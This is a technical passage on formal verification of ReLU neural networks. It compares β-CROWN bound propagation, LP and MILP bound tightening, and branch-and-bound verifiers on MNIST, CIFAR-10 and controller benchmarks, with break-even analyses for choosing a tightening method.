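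In the example, the LP has two lower constraints on h₁: h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x. Multiplying them by 1 − α and α, respectively, and adding them gives h₁ ≥ αx. Choosing a slope therefore means choosing multipliers for the two lower sides of the triangle. CROWN's backward pass determines the multipliers for the network's equations and for the upper sides, which leaves one free number per unstable ReLU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Beta-CROWN* that the best slopes give exactly the LP's optimum if both methods use the same fixed bounds on earlier neurons. This holds for the network's output and for any hidden neuron. In practice the verifier takes only a few gradient steps, so its bound is usually somewhat looser than the LP's.

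### β-CROWN: adding case splits

β-CROWN includes the constraint from each case split through a multiplier β ≥ 0.

In the toy network from the background section, the inputs lie in [−2, 2] and the two pre-activation values are x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. Suppose the verifier assumes that the first neuron is active, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Adding β(x₁ + x₂) to the second neuron's value cannot make it smaller, so

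−x₁ − x₂ ≤ (β − 1)(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 4·|β − 1|.

With β = 0, the upper bound is 4, the same as without the split. It falls to 2 with β = 0.5 and to 0 with β = 1, which again matches the LP. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient steps.

The multipliers can also reveal that a subproblem contains no inputs. Suppose the verifier has assumed b ≥ 0, but the other constraints imply b ≤ −1. The lower bound on the output may include the term −βb, which is at least β. Raising β then raises the bound without limit, so the assumption must contradict the other constraints. Wang and colleagues explain that without these multipliers, a CROWN-based search still needs an LP solver to detect such contradictions and guarantee a complete answer.

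### When jointly optimized bounds beat an LP

An LP builds its triangle relaxations from fixed bounds on earlier neurons, but β-CROWN can adjust those bounds during the optimization. Each earlier bound has its own slopes and multipliers, which β-CROWN updates using the gradient of the final bound.

The result can therefore be tighter than that of an LP whose earlier bounds come from a quick pass of bound propagation, which Wang and colleagues describe as typical of previous LP-based verifiers. The gain can be large, as in the worked example, where tightening the bounds on the hidden neurons lowered the LP's upper bound on 2h₁ + h₂ from 8 to 5.

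However, joint optimization cannot give tighter bounds than the full layer-by-layer procedure if that procedure uses the same constraints and solves every earlier LP to optimality. Tightening an earlier bound shrinks its triangle and never loosens a later bound, so the procedure obtains the tightest bounds the triangles allow. Joint optimization saves time by improving all the bounds together instead of solving each earlier program separately.

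Wang and colleagues also share slopes to limit the number of variables. In a network with five layers of 100 unstable neurons, separate slopes for every hidden bound would require 200,000 variables. Sharing slopes among all the neurons in a layer reduces this to 2,000, but the shared slopes may not be the best for any particular neuron.

### What the GPU gains in speed

Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 properties of a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property. The verifiers in this table all used the BaB-SR branching rule and differed mainly in how they computed bounds.

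| Bounds from | Average time | Average branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver on a CPU | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| BDD+ on a GPU | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Active Set on a GPU | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN on a GPU | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |

The LP-based verifier took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN took about 0.4 milliseconds, so β-CROWN could explore far more branches and still finish sooner. With the branching rule FSB, β-CROWN's average time fell to 118 seconds and its timeouts to 3%. The times for the other methods come from their own publications, so hardware may account for some of the difference.

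Active Set uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle relaxation. It explored far fewer branches than β-CROWN but took about 70 times as long on each. On this benchmark, the tighter relaxation did not make up for the extra time per branch.

### Solving LPs on a GPU

BDD+ and β-CROWN are in effect specialized GPU solvers for the LP's dual. BDD+ divides the problem by layer, solves each part with a formula, and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree. According to Wang and colleagues, the relaxation in BDD+ is only as tight as the LP, and the method needs many iterations to converge.

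General-purpose LP solvers such as PDLP can also run on GPUs. PDLP mainly multiplies matrices by vectors, which GPUs do quickly, whereas the simplex method solves systems of equations at each step. A verifier could use a solver like PDLP for per-neuron LPs, but it would have to batch many small programs to use the GPU fully. It should also recompute each bound from the multipliers, as described in the section on safe bounds, because such solvers often stop at an approximate solution. The specialized solvers already work in batches and produce a valid bound at every step, so a general solver would have to converge faster to be worth using.

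### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Before these GPU methods, Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much LPs could achieve without a search in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They solved one LP for each bound on each hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each wrong label. They ran the open-source solver ECOS on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took about 100 million solver jobs and more than 22 CPU-years, or roughly seven seconds per job.

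These running times are longer than a modern verifier's would be. Salman and colleagues did not simplify the programs for stable neurons, which they suspected had slowed down the LPs for robustly trained networks.

The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of images that the network misclassified before or after an attack. The other columns give the share that each method failed to prove robust. The MILP verifier had a time limit of one hour per query.

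| Training | ε | Attack | MILP | LPs for every neuron | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| With adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the first two networks, the LPs proved about 10% more of the images robust than bound propagation did. The MILP verifier proved another 17% on the first and 27% on the second, even though it often ran out of time. On the third network, whose training had already made the fast bounds tight, all the methods gave similar results.

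The LPs helped more on deeper networks. For an ordinarily trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, Salman and colleagues measured the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness, averaged over ten images. Bound propagation reached 0.0126. Using an LP only for the output raised this to 0.0133, and using LPs for every neuron raised it to 0.0168, so most of the improvement came from tightening the hidden neurons' bounds. Attacks succeeded only at about 0.0458, roughly 2.7 times the best proven value.

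Salman and colleagues showed that this limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately using only the bounds on its input. It applies to α-CROWN at the root, regardless of the number of gradient steps. Case splits and binary variables avoid the limit because they treat some ReLUs exactly.

Tighter relaxations can avoid it too. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that enters it. This gives constraints such as h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, which made the LP exact in the worked example. A neuron may need exponentially many such constraints, but the paper's algorithm finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. The paper's faster method, based on bound propagation, gave better results than the best possible triangle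 LP.

The experiments by Salman and colleagues show that a verifier leaves many robust images unproved unless it goes on to search, whether it solves the LPs exactly or approximates them quickly on a GPU. The experiments did not include case splits, so they do not show how much LP bounds would shorten a search.

### Combining MILPs with a GPU search

Wang and colleagues used MILPs themselves on four small MNIST networks. This version, which later work calls refined β-CROWN, spends 80% of its time budget on MILPs for some of the hidden neurons. It then searches with β-CROWN, starting from the tighter bounds. On 1,000 images, it compared well with methods that use relaxations tighter than the triangle:

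| Network | OptC2V | PRIMA | Refined β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 100 neurons | 42.9% (137 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| Eight layers of 200 neurons | 52.8% (3,451 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |

The percentages are the shares of images proved robust, and the times are averages per image. OptC2V is the LP-based method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, and PRIMA uses constraints that link several neurons.

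Hybrid MILP, by Liao and colleagues, reverses the order. It runs α,β-CROWN first, for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses the partial MILPs described earlier only on the images that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided.

A third combination, GCP-CROWN, obtains cutting planes from the MILP solver CPLEX. These extra constraints remove points from the relaxation but keep every point the network can actually produce. GCP-CROWN gives each constraint a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits, and continues bound propagation on the GPU.

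### Head-to-head results

Liao and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN, refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP on the first 100 images of each dataset. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. "5×100" means five layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
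| MNIST 5×100 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | Not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 22% (9 s) | 20% (373 s) | Not run | 11% (417 s) |
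| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | Not run | 0% (2 s) |

α,β-CROWN settled at most five more images per network when given 67 times as long. The number of branches it needs to process can grow exponentially with the number of levels of splits, but the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time. MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, also left 50% of the images for the 5×100 network undecided after 2,000 seconds.

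Both combined methods did much better on the small MNIST networks. On 5×100 they left the same number of images undecided, so most of the gain there seems to come from tight bounds on hidden neurons rather than from a particular way of choosing binary variables. On 5×200, refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP differed by one image. Partial MILPs had a clearer advantage on the eight-layer networks because, according to Liao and colleagues, refined β-CROWN has time to run full MILPs on only some of the neurons.

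A large network is not necessarily hard to verify. The ResNet has 107,496 ReLUs and the 5×100 network has only 500, but every method that ran on the ResNet resolved all its images in about two seconds. Its training made it easy to verify but less accurate, and it classifies only 29% of the images correctly. Liao and colleagues chose the other six networks because they are hard, so the large gains may not carry over to typical queries.

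The times are not directly comparable either. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with more than 4,096 parallel threads, while the partial MILPs ran on 20 CPU threads. Liao and colleagues also tuned the number of binary variables for these networks, but kept α,β-CROWN's published settings except for the time limit.

The difference can be large on a hard query. For one MNIST image on the 6×500 network, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness only up to ε = 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds. Partial MILPs reached about 0.105, close to the 0.11 at which a counterexample exists. The paper prints the partial-MILP value as 1.054, which must be a misplaced decimal point.

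### Marabou, nnenum and a single full MILP

Liao and colleagues also ran three verifiers without GPU branch-and-bound on the 5×100 network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The results below cover the same 100 images, of which at most 90 can be robust. The counts for the combined methods are calculated from the number of images they left undecided.

| Verifier | Images proved robust | Average time |
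|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 28 | 6,200 s |
| Full MILP | 40 | 6,100 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | 40 | 1,026 s |
| nnenum | 49 | 4,995 s |
| Refined β-CROWN | 77 | 92 s |
| Hybrid MILP | 77 | 46 s |

The full MILP and Hybrid MILP both use Gurobi and binary variables, but the full MILP passes the whole query to the solver at once. After a short GPU run, Hybrid MILP first bounds the neurons with many small programs, which let it prove nearly twice as many images in less than a hundredth of the time.

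Marabou might have done better with solver-based tightening, which is off by default. The combined methods' strong results suggest that partial MILPs at the root are worth testing in Marabou. But its search runs on CPUs, and this comparison does not show how much the tighter bounds would help.

nnenum did well on 5×100 but not on the convolutional network. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, it left 40% of the CNN-B-Adv images undecided, twice as many as α,β-CROWN.

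Liao and colleagues could not run GCP-CROWN because they did not have CPLEX. In published results for 200 other images on CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN proved 48.5% robust in 58 seconds on average, compared with 46.5% in 32 seconds for β-CROWN. Adding cutting planes thus gained 2 percentage points, less than Hybrid MILP gained over α,β-CROWN on the images used to test it.

### What the competition results measure

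α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026. According to Liao and colleagues, the competition has mostly used queries that tools can settle within tens of seconds, which favours fast bounds and a large search. The rankings are therefore good evidence for GPU methods on such queries, but not on the harder ones in the table above. They are also not a comparison of tools with and without solvers, because a verifier built on GPU bounds can still call a MILP solver, as refined β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN do.

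Hybrid MILP would have trouble finishing some hard queries within competition time limits, which are typically 300 seconds per query. On CNN-B-Adv, only 22% of the images reached its second stage, but that stage raised the average time for all 100 images from about 9 to 417 seconds, or by about half an hour for each image that needed partial MILPs. On 5×100, the same calculation gives about 70 seconds, which would be well within the limit.

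## When the cost is repaid by a smaller search

Tightening saves time only if solving the programs takes less time than the search it avoids. The programs' running time can be estimated in advance, but the number of search nodes that tighter bounds will remove is unknown until the search runs. Published measurements give some guidance, although several omit the time spent on tightening and most come from MILP solvers rather than SMT-based verifiers.

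### The break-even condition

Suppose the verifier tightens bounds once, at the root, with two programs per unstable neuron. This saves time if

nodes avoided × time per node > 2 × neurons × time per program ÷ threads.

With 400 unstable neurons, 8 threads and 0.02 seconds per search node, the thresholds are:

| Program | Time per program | Time for tightening | Nodes it must save |
|---|---|---|---|
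| LP | 0.05 s | 5 s | 250 |
| MILP | 2 s | 200 s | 10,000 |

Tightening cannot save more nodes than the search would have needed without it. If it halves the tree, tightening with LPs saves time overall only on queries that would otherwise need more than 500 nodes (10 seconds), and tightening with MILPs only on those that would need more than 20,000 (400 seconds).

The time per node is elapsed time, so faster search hardware raises both thresholds. If the search also keeps all 8 threads busy, it finishes a node every 2.5 milliseconds, and the thresholds become 2,000 and 80,000 nodes. At β-CROWN's speed of about 0.4 milliseconds per branch, they would be 12,500 and 500,000.

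The condition assumes that each node takes as long as before. In practice, nodes often become faster too, because stable neurons simplify the calculation.

With a 300-second time limit, the search can process 15,000 nodes without tightening, 14,750 after the LPs and 5,000 after the MILPs. If a query would just miss the limit without tightening, the LPs need to shrink its tree by about 2% for the search to finish in time, and the MILPs by about two thirds. LPs at the root are therefore a low-risk choice if the aim is to solve as many queries as possible, even though they slow down the easy ones.

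### Why one stable neuron can save half the tree or nothing

If the search has to try every combination of states of ten unstable neurons, the tree has 2,047 nodes. Proving one of the neurons stable shrinks the tree to 1,023 nodes, which saves about 20 seconds at 0.02 seconds per node. But the tree shrinks only where the search would have split on that neuron, which may be in one branch or nowhere.

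The width of a neuron's bounds is a poor guide to which case applies. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* gives an example with two neurons, A and B, whose outputs have equal weight. A has bounds of −2 and 18, and B has bounds of −4 and 4. The relaxation fails to prove the property at a point where A's pre-activation value is 8 and B's is 0. The triangle's upper side there is 9 for A and 2 for B, which exceeds the true ReLU outputs by 1 and 2 respectively. Suppose this point is the LP's solution and the bound on the output is 1.5 too low. Making A exact raises the bound by at most 1, so the verifier still has to split, whereas making B exact could close the node.

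The number of newly stable neurons is an unreliable measure of the time saved. Checking whether the search would have split on those neurons without the tightening is more informative.

### Sharing the cost among queries

Bounds computed without an output condition hold for every query on the same input region. For example, proving an MNIST image robust can take nine queries, one for each wrong label. If the verifier reuses the bounds for all nine, they need to eliminate only about 28 nodes per query to offset the work of solving the LPs, or about 1,100 per query for the MILPs.

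The bounds also hold for any region inside the original one, such as the same image with a smaller ε, although fresh bounds would be tighter. Reusing bounds from a much larger region can add more time to the search than it saves on computing bounds, as happened when Tjeng and colleagues tested bounds that held for all valid images.

Other kinds of preprocessing show the same pattern. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) describes simplifying a network before a MILP solver analyses it. The simplification took longer than solving the MILPs on the smallest benchmarks, but it accounted for a negligible share of the time on the three largest. Several MILP runs can reuse the same simplified network.

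### LP and MILP bounds on MNIST networks

Badilla and colleagues compared MILP bounds, LP bounds, and naive bounds that give every neuron in a layer the same range. They trained 96 MNIST networks with four architectures, two types of weight penalty at three strengths, and four pruning thresholds. The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds, but the gap grew with depth. The LPs were also faster to solve than the MILPs, and their running time depended less on how heavily the network had been pruned.

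They then tested how the bounds affected a later search. For one network of each architecture, they took ten images and used Gurobi to find the change of up to 0.18 per pixel that most favoured a different label. They limited Gurobi to an hour per problem.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved to optimality | MILP bounds best, then LP, then naive |
| Problems solved to within 1% of the optimum | LP bounds best overall |
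| Shallower networks | All three types of bounds reached 1%, and naive bounds worked well |
| Two layers of 800 neurons | LP bounds ahead of MILP bounds |
| Deepest networks | MILP bounds best |

The 1% measure is closer to what verification requires, because a robustness query depends only on whether the optimum is positive or negative, and a relative gap below 1% is enough to determine its sign.

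LP bounds sometimes did better than tighter MILP bounds, which is surprising because Badilla and colleagues did not count the tightening time in these runs. Chance is one possible explanation, since small changes in the coefficients can change a MILP solver's search, and there were only ten problems per architecture.

The experiment leaves out the tightening time because its importance depends on how often the bounds will be used. For a single query, including it would favour LPs over MILPs, and on shallow networks it would favour naive bounds over both. In the network with 800 neurons per layer, the second layer needs 1,600 programs. If four ran at a time and each took one second, they would add 400 seconds before the search began. The experiment therefore supports LPs as a default, but it doesn't show that, on deep networks, MILP bounds save more search time than they take to compute.

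### LP tightening on 1,080 small networks

Plate and colleagues tested LP tightening on a different task, which was to find a network's smallest output. They solved each problem once with interval bounds and once with LP bounds, giving Gurobi 300 seconds each time. Each network approximated one of three mathematical functions and had two inputs, one to ten hidden layers, and 25 or 50 neurons per layer.

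| Measure | Interval bounds | LP bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 1,080 | 911 | 912 |
| Relative solve time (geometric mean) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Relative distance between bounds (geometric mean) | 1 | 0.54 |
| Average change in share of stable neurons | – | +5.5 percentage points |

The 0.57 appears to leave out the tightening time. Plate and colleagues describe it as a ratio of the times for the minimization problem, and they give no separate time for the LPs. The ratio also covers only networks solved with both sets of bounds.

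With an average saving of 43%, tightening reduces the total time if it takes less than 43% of the original solve time. In a network with ten layers of 50 neurons, the layers after the first need 900 LPs. At 10 milliseconds each on one thread, these take 9 seconds, so at the average saving the original problem would have to take more than about 21 seconds for tightening to help. On problems that Gurobi already solves in a few seconds, LP tightening would probably increase the total time.

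LP tightening solved only one more problem within the time limit. Cutting the time by 43% brings an unsolved problem under the limit only if it would otherwise finish within about 1.75 times the limit, and many of the unsolved problems may have needed far longer.

Two thirds of the networks used a clipped ReLU, which stops rising at a fixed value. LP tightening improved their bounds less, so the average may understate its effect on ordinary ReLUs.

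Training made a much larger difference than tightening. With a moderate penalty on large weights, Gurobi solved 352 of 360 problems, compared with 151 without the penalty. On problems solved in both cases, the penalty cut the solve time to about 11% of what it was without it. Someone who can retrain the network may gain more by retraining than from any tightening method, though strong penalties made the networks less accurate.

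Plate and colleagues did not test MILP tightening, which they judged too costly.

### Neural controllers: counting both costs

Sosnin and Tsay report bounding time and solve time separately, so the break-even condition can be checked directly against their results. They tested 100 deep controllers with six layers of ten neurons and 100 wide ones with a single layer of 60. The task was to find how far the controlled system could move in one randomly chosen direction after four time steps (four copies of the network). The time limit for Gurobi on the final problem was one hour.

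The table's row with partitions uses a stronger encoding that splits each neuron's weighted sum into four parts. Its relaxation is tighter than the triangle relaxation but needs more variables. Each total is the sum of the two average times.

| Bounds from | Time for bounds, deep | Solve time, deep | Total, deep | Solved of 100, deep | Total, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 996 s | 76 | 63 s |
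| CROWN | 1.4 s | 933 s | 935 s | 73 | 76 s |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 637 s | 82 | 54 s |
| LPs | 9.4 s | 423 s | 433 s | 86 | 47 s |
| LPs with partitions | 85 s | 272 s | 357 s | 96 | 66 s |
| Single-layer window | 1.7 s | 809 s | 811 s | 76 | 66 s |
| MILPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 1,132 s | 100 | 439 s |

On the deep controllers, ordinary LPs took 8 seconds longer than CROWN but cut solving time by 510 seconds. They were also faster than α-CROWN, which needed more time to converge on these problems. The networks were too small to benefit much from a GPU. On the wide controllers, LPs gave the lowest total time, but saved only about 15 seconds compared with interval arithmetic.

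MILP bounds made the final problem almost trivial, but they took too long to compute to be worthwhile for a single direction. Describing everywhere the system can go requires many directions, which can all share the same bounds. On the deep controllers, MILPs give the lowest total time once there are at least four directions. On the wide controllers, they become faster than the LPs with partitions at 19 directions.

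These totals probably understate the value of tight bounds, because the average solve times include only problems that every method solved. The verifier also solved 24 more of the deep problems with MILP bounds than with interval bounds.

In a separate test with one copy of the network, MILP bounds saved more time than they took to compute. Sosnin and Tsay looked for the largest difference between the network and the controller it imitates. On the deep networks, MILP bounds took 5.5 seconds to compute and reduced the average solve time from 1,238 seconds with interval bounds to 885. The number of problems solved rose from 67 to 73. Sosnin and Tsay recommend the tightest bounds available for such small networks.

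### Tightening at every node

Tightening bounds at every node instead of only at the root saves time only if it reduces the number of nodes by a larger factor than it increases the time per node. Zhou and colleagues found cases where it did and cases where it didn't. The table gives their results from adding complete clipping, the more compute-intensive form of their GPU tightening method, to α,β-CROWN. In these three competition benchmarks, the search splits the input region instead of ReLUs.

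| Benchmark | Reduction in subproblems | Increase in time per subproblem | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 27-fold | 20-fold | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 4.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On nn4sys, complete clipping removed more than half of the subproblems but made the verifier 80% slower. A simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box and uses the smaller box to update all the bounds. When Zhou and colleagues applied relaxed clipping after each split, it removed 48% of the subproblems, nearly as many as complete clipping, and cut the total time to 1,166 seconds.

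Complete clipping, the more computationally demanding method, was worthwhile on very hard queries. On the largest of three control problems, it finished in about 29 hours, while α,β-CROWN alone and the version with relaxed clipping both reached the three-day limit.

Zhou and colleagues also tried Gurobi LPs in place of their GPU method. Even with a limit of ten simplex steps per LP, each round of tightening took 2.47 seconds, compared with 0.0028 seconds for the GPU method, for similar accuracy. Solver calls at every node are therefore very unlikely to reduce the total running time of a GPU search.

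*FocusBranch* (2026) limits solver calls in a different way. It verifies robustness against arbitrary changes to a few pixels, using bound propagation for most of the search. It calls a MILP solver only when bound propagation leaves a subproblem undecided and the verifier cannot split it further. Only 206 of the 2,799 queries it verified (7.4%) needed the solver. These MILPs settle whole subproblems rather than bound individual neurons, and the count omits queries that the verifier failed to prove. Still, the result supports trying fast methods first and using MILPs only for the rest.

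### What carries over from optimization to verification

Plate and colleagues minimized a network's output, while a verifier only has to determine whether the output can cross a threshold, so it can stop once it has proved the sign and often needs less search. A verifier's input region is also usually small, so fast bounds may already make most neurons stable. An optimization problem typically covers the network's whole input range, which leaves more room for LPs to tighten the bounds. Those bounds may also be reused across many optimization runs if the range stays the same, whereas robustness queries about different images need new bounds.

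The search methods also differ. The three studies of root tightening described above all used Gurobi for the final search, which starts from a weaker relaxation when the big-M coefficients are loose. Marabou recomputes its DeepPoly bounds at every search state, which may make up for some of the looseness at the root. This could help explain why LPs without extra constraints brought no overall gain when Shmuel and Katz tested them in Marabou. The speed-ups measured with Gurobi are therefore optimistic estimates for Marabou.

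Gurobi can also tighten bounds on its own. Its *OBBT* documentation describes the default setting as automatic and "rather moderate", so tests of a verifier that passes the whole query to Gurobi should compare the verifier's own tightening against that default.

Optimization also allows pruning the network, which verification may not. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* reports speed-ups of one to four orders of magnitude from removing weights or neurons. It also proves that setting weights to zero never widens the interval bounds if the other weights stay the same. A verifier can use this approach only if the user deploys the pruned network, because a proof about the pruned network does not apply to the original.

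### A procedure for choosing

A short trial can replace most of the guesswork:

1. Compute bounds by bound propagation and spend a few seconds looking for a counterexample.
2. Run the normal search for 10 to 30 seconds, as Hybrid MILP does. Record the time per node and which neurons the search splits on.
3. If the query is still open, choose about 40 unstable neurons spread over the layers after the first. Solve both LPs for each, then both partial MILPs, then both full MILPs with a time limit.
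4. Record the average time of each type of program and how many neurons it stabilizes.
5. Scale the results up to all unstable neurons, and move to a more expensive type only if the extra nodes it must save seem achievable.
6. Check the choice by running complete searches, with and without tightening, on a few queries.

Suppose the trial gives these invented results for 400 unstable neurons, with 8 threads and 0.02 seconds per node:

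| Measure | LP | Partial MILP | Full MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Stabilized in the sample of 40 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Estimate for all 400 | 40 | 100 | 110 |
| Time for all 400 | 5 s | 50 s | 200 s |
| Extra nodes to save, compared with the option to its left | 250 | 2,250 | 7,500 |

Here partial MILPs look promising for a query that needs many thousands of nodes. Full MILPs would stabilize about ten more neurons, but to be worthwhile they would have to save another 7,500 nodes. That is plausible only if the search often splits on those ten neurons.

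The estimates are rough. If 4 neurons in a sample of 40 are stable, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The sample also understates the benefit in deep layers, because a full pass would tighten the earlier layers first. Tighter bounds can help even when a neuron stays unstable, which is why the final step is to compare complete searches.

The sample takes about 26 seconds, most of it spent on the full MILPs. For a batch of similar queries, the verifier can run the trial on a few of them and use the same setting for the rest.

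### Signs that favour each option

The network and the query often rule out some options before any sampling:

| Option | Depth | Unstable neurons | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver tightening | One or two hidden layers | Few, or LPs stabilize almost none of the sample | The fast search finishes within seconds |
| LPs | Several hidden layers | Many, and LPs stabilize a useful share | The search needs at least several hundred nodes |
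| Partial MILPs | Deep enough for LP bounds to become loose | LPs stabilize few, and partial MILPs clearly more | The fast search stalls |
| Full MILPs | A small network, or only the early layers of a larger one | Few enough in earlier layers for the programs to finish | The fast search stalls, or many queries share the bounds |

Full MILPs become harder with depth, so the deep networks that need them most are often those where they cannot finish.

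The more neurons bound propagation leaves unstable, the more there is to gain from tightening, but the longer full MILPs take. *E-Globe* (2026) found in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the running time of full MILPs grew exponentially with the number of binary variables, so a large share of unstable neurons favours LPs or partial MILPs. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* recommends its windowed MILPs for networks where bound propagation cannot provide tight enough bounds.

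The difficulty of a query is hard to judge in advance, but the early part of the search gives some evidence. The search may finish soon without tightening if the output bound is rising steadily and the number of open nodes is falling. If the number of open nodes keeps growing, tightening is worth trying. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* presents a model that predicts during the search whether a query will finish in the remaining time. The method uses this prediction to stop runs that are unlikely to finish in time, but a verifier could also use it to decide when to switch to solver-based tightening, as long as enough time remains to solve the programs.

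### Queries with a counterexample

Tightening tends to save less on satisfiable queries because, as *Closing the Loop* points out, a counterexample in one subproblem is enough to end the search.

As a rough model, suppose the search visits the leaves of the tree in a fixed order and one random leaf contains a counterexample. On average, the search reaches it halfway through, so tightening saves about half as many nodes as it would on an unsatisfiable query with the same tree. The LPs in the first example would then have to remove 500 nodes from the full tree instead of 250. If m leaves contain counterexamples, the search covers about 1/(m + 1) of the tree before finding one.

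It is not known in advance whether a query has a counterexample, but the verifier can search for one with fast attacks before it tightens any bounds. This settles many satisfiable queries in seconds. The remaining queries have either no counterexample or one that is hard to find, and tight bounds can help in both cases by ruling out parts of the search tree.

Solver calls can also find counterexamples. Each incumbent from a per-neuron program includes an input to the network. Running the network on that input takes almost no time, and if the output is in the undesired region, the verifier can stop without solving the remaining programs.
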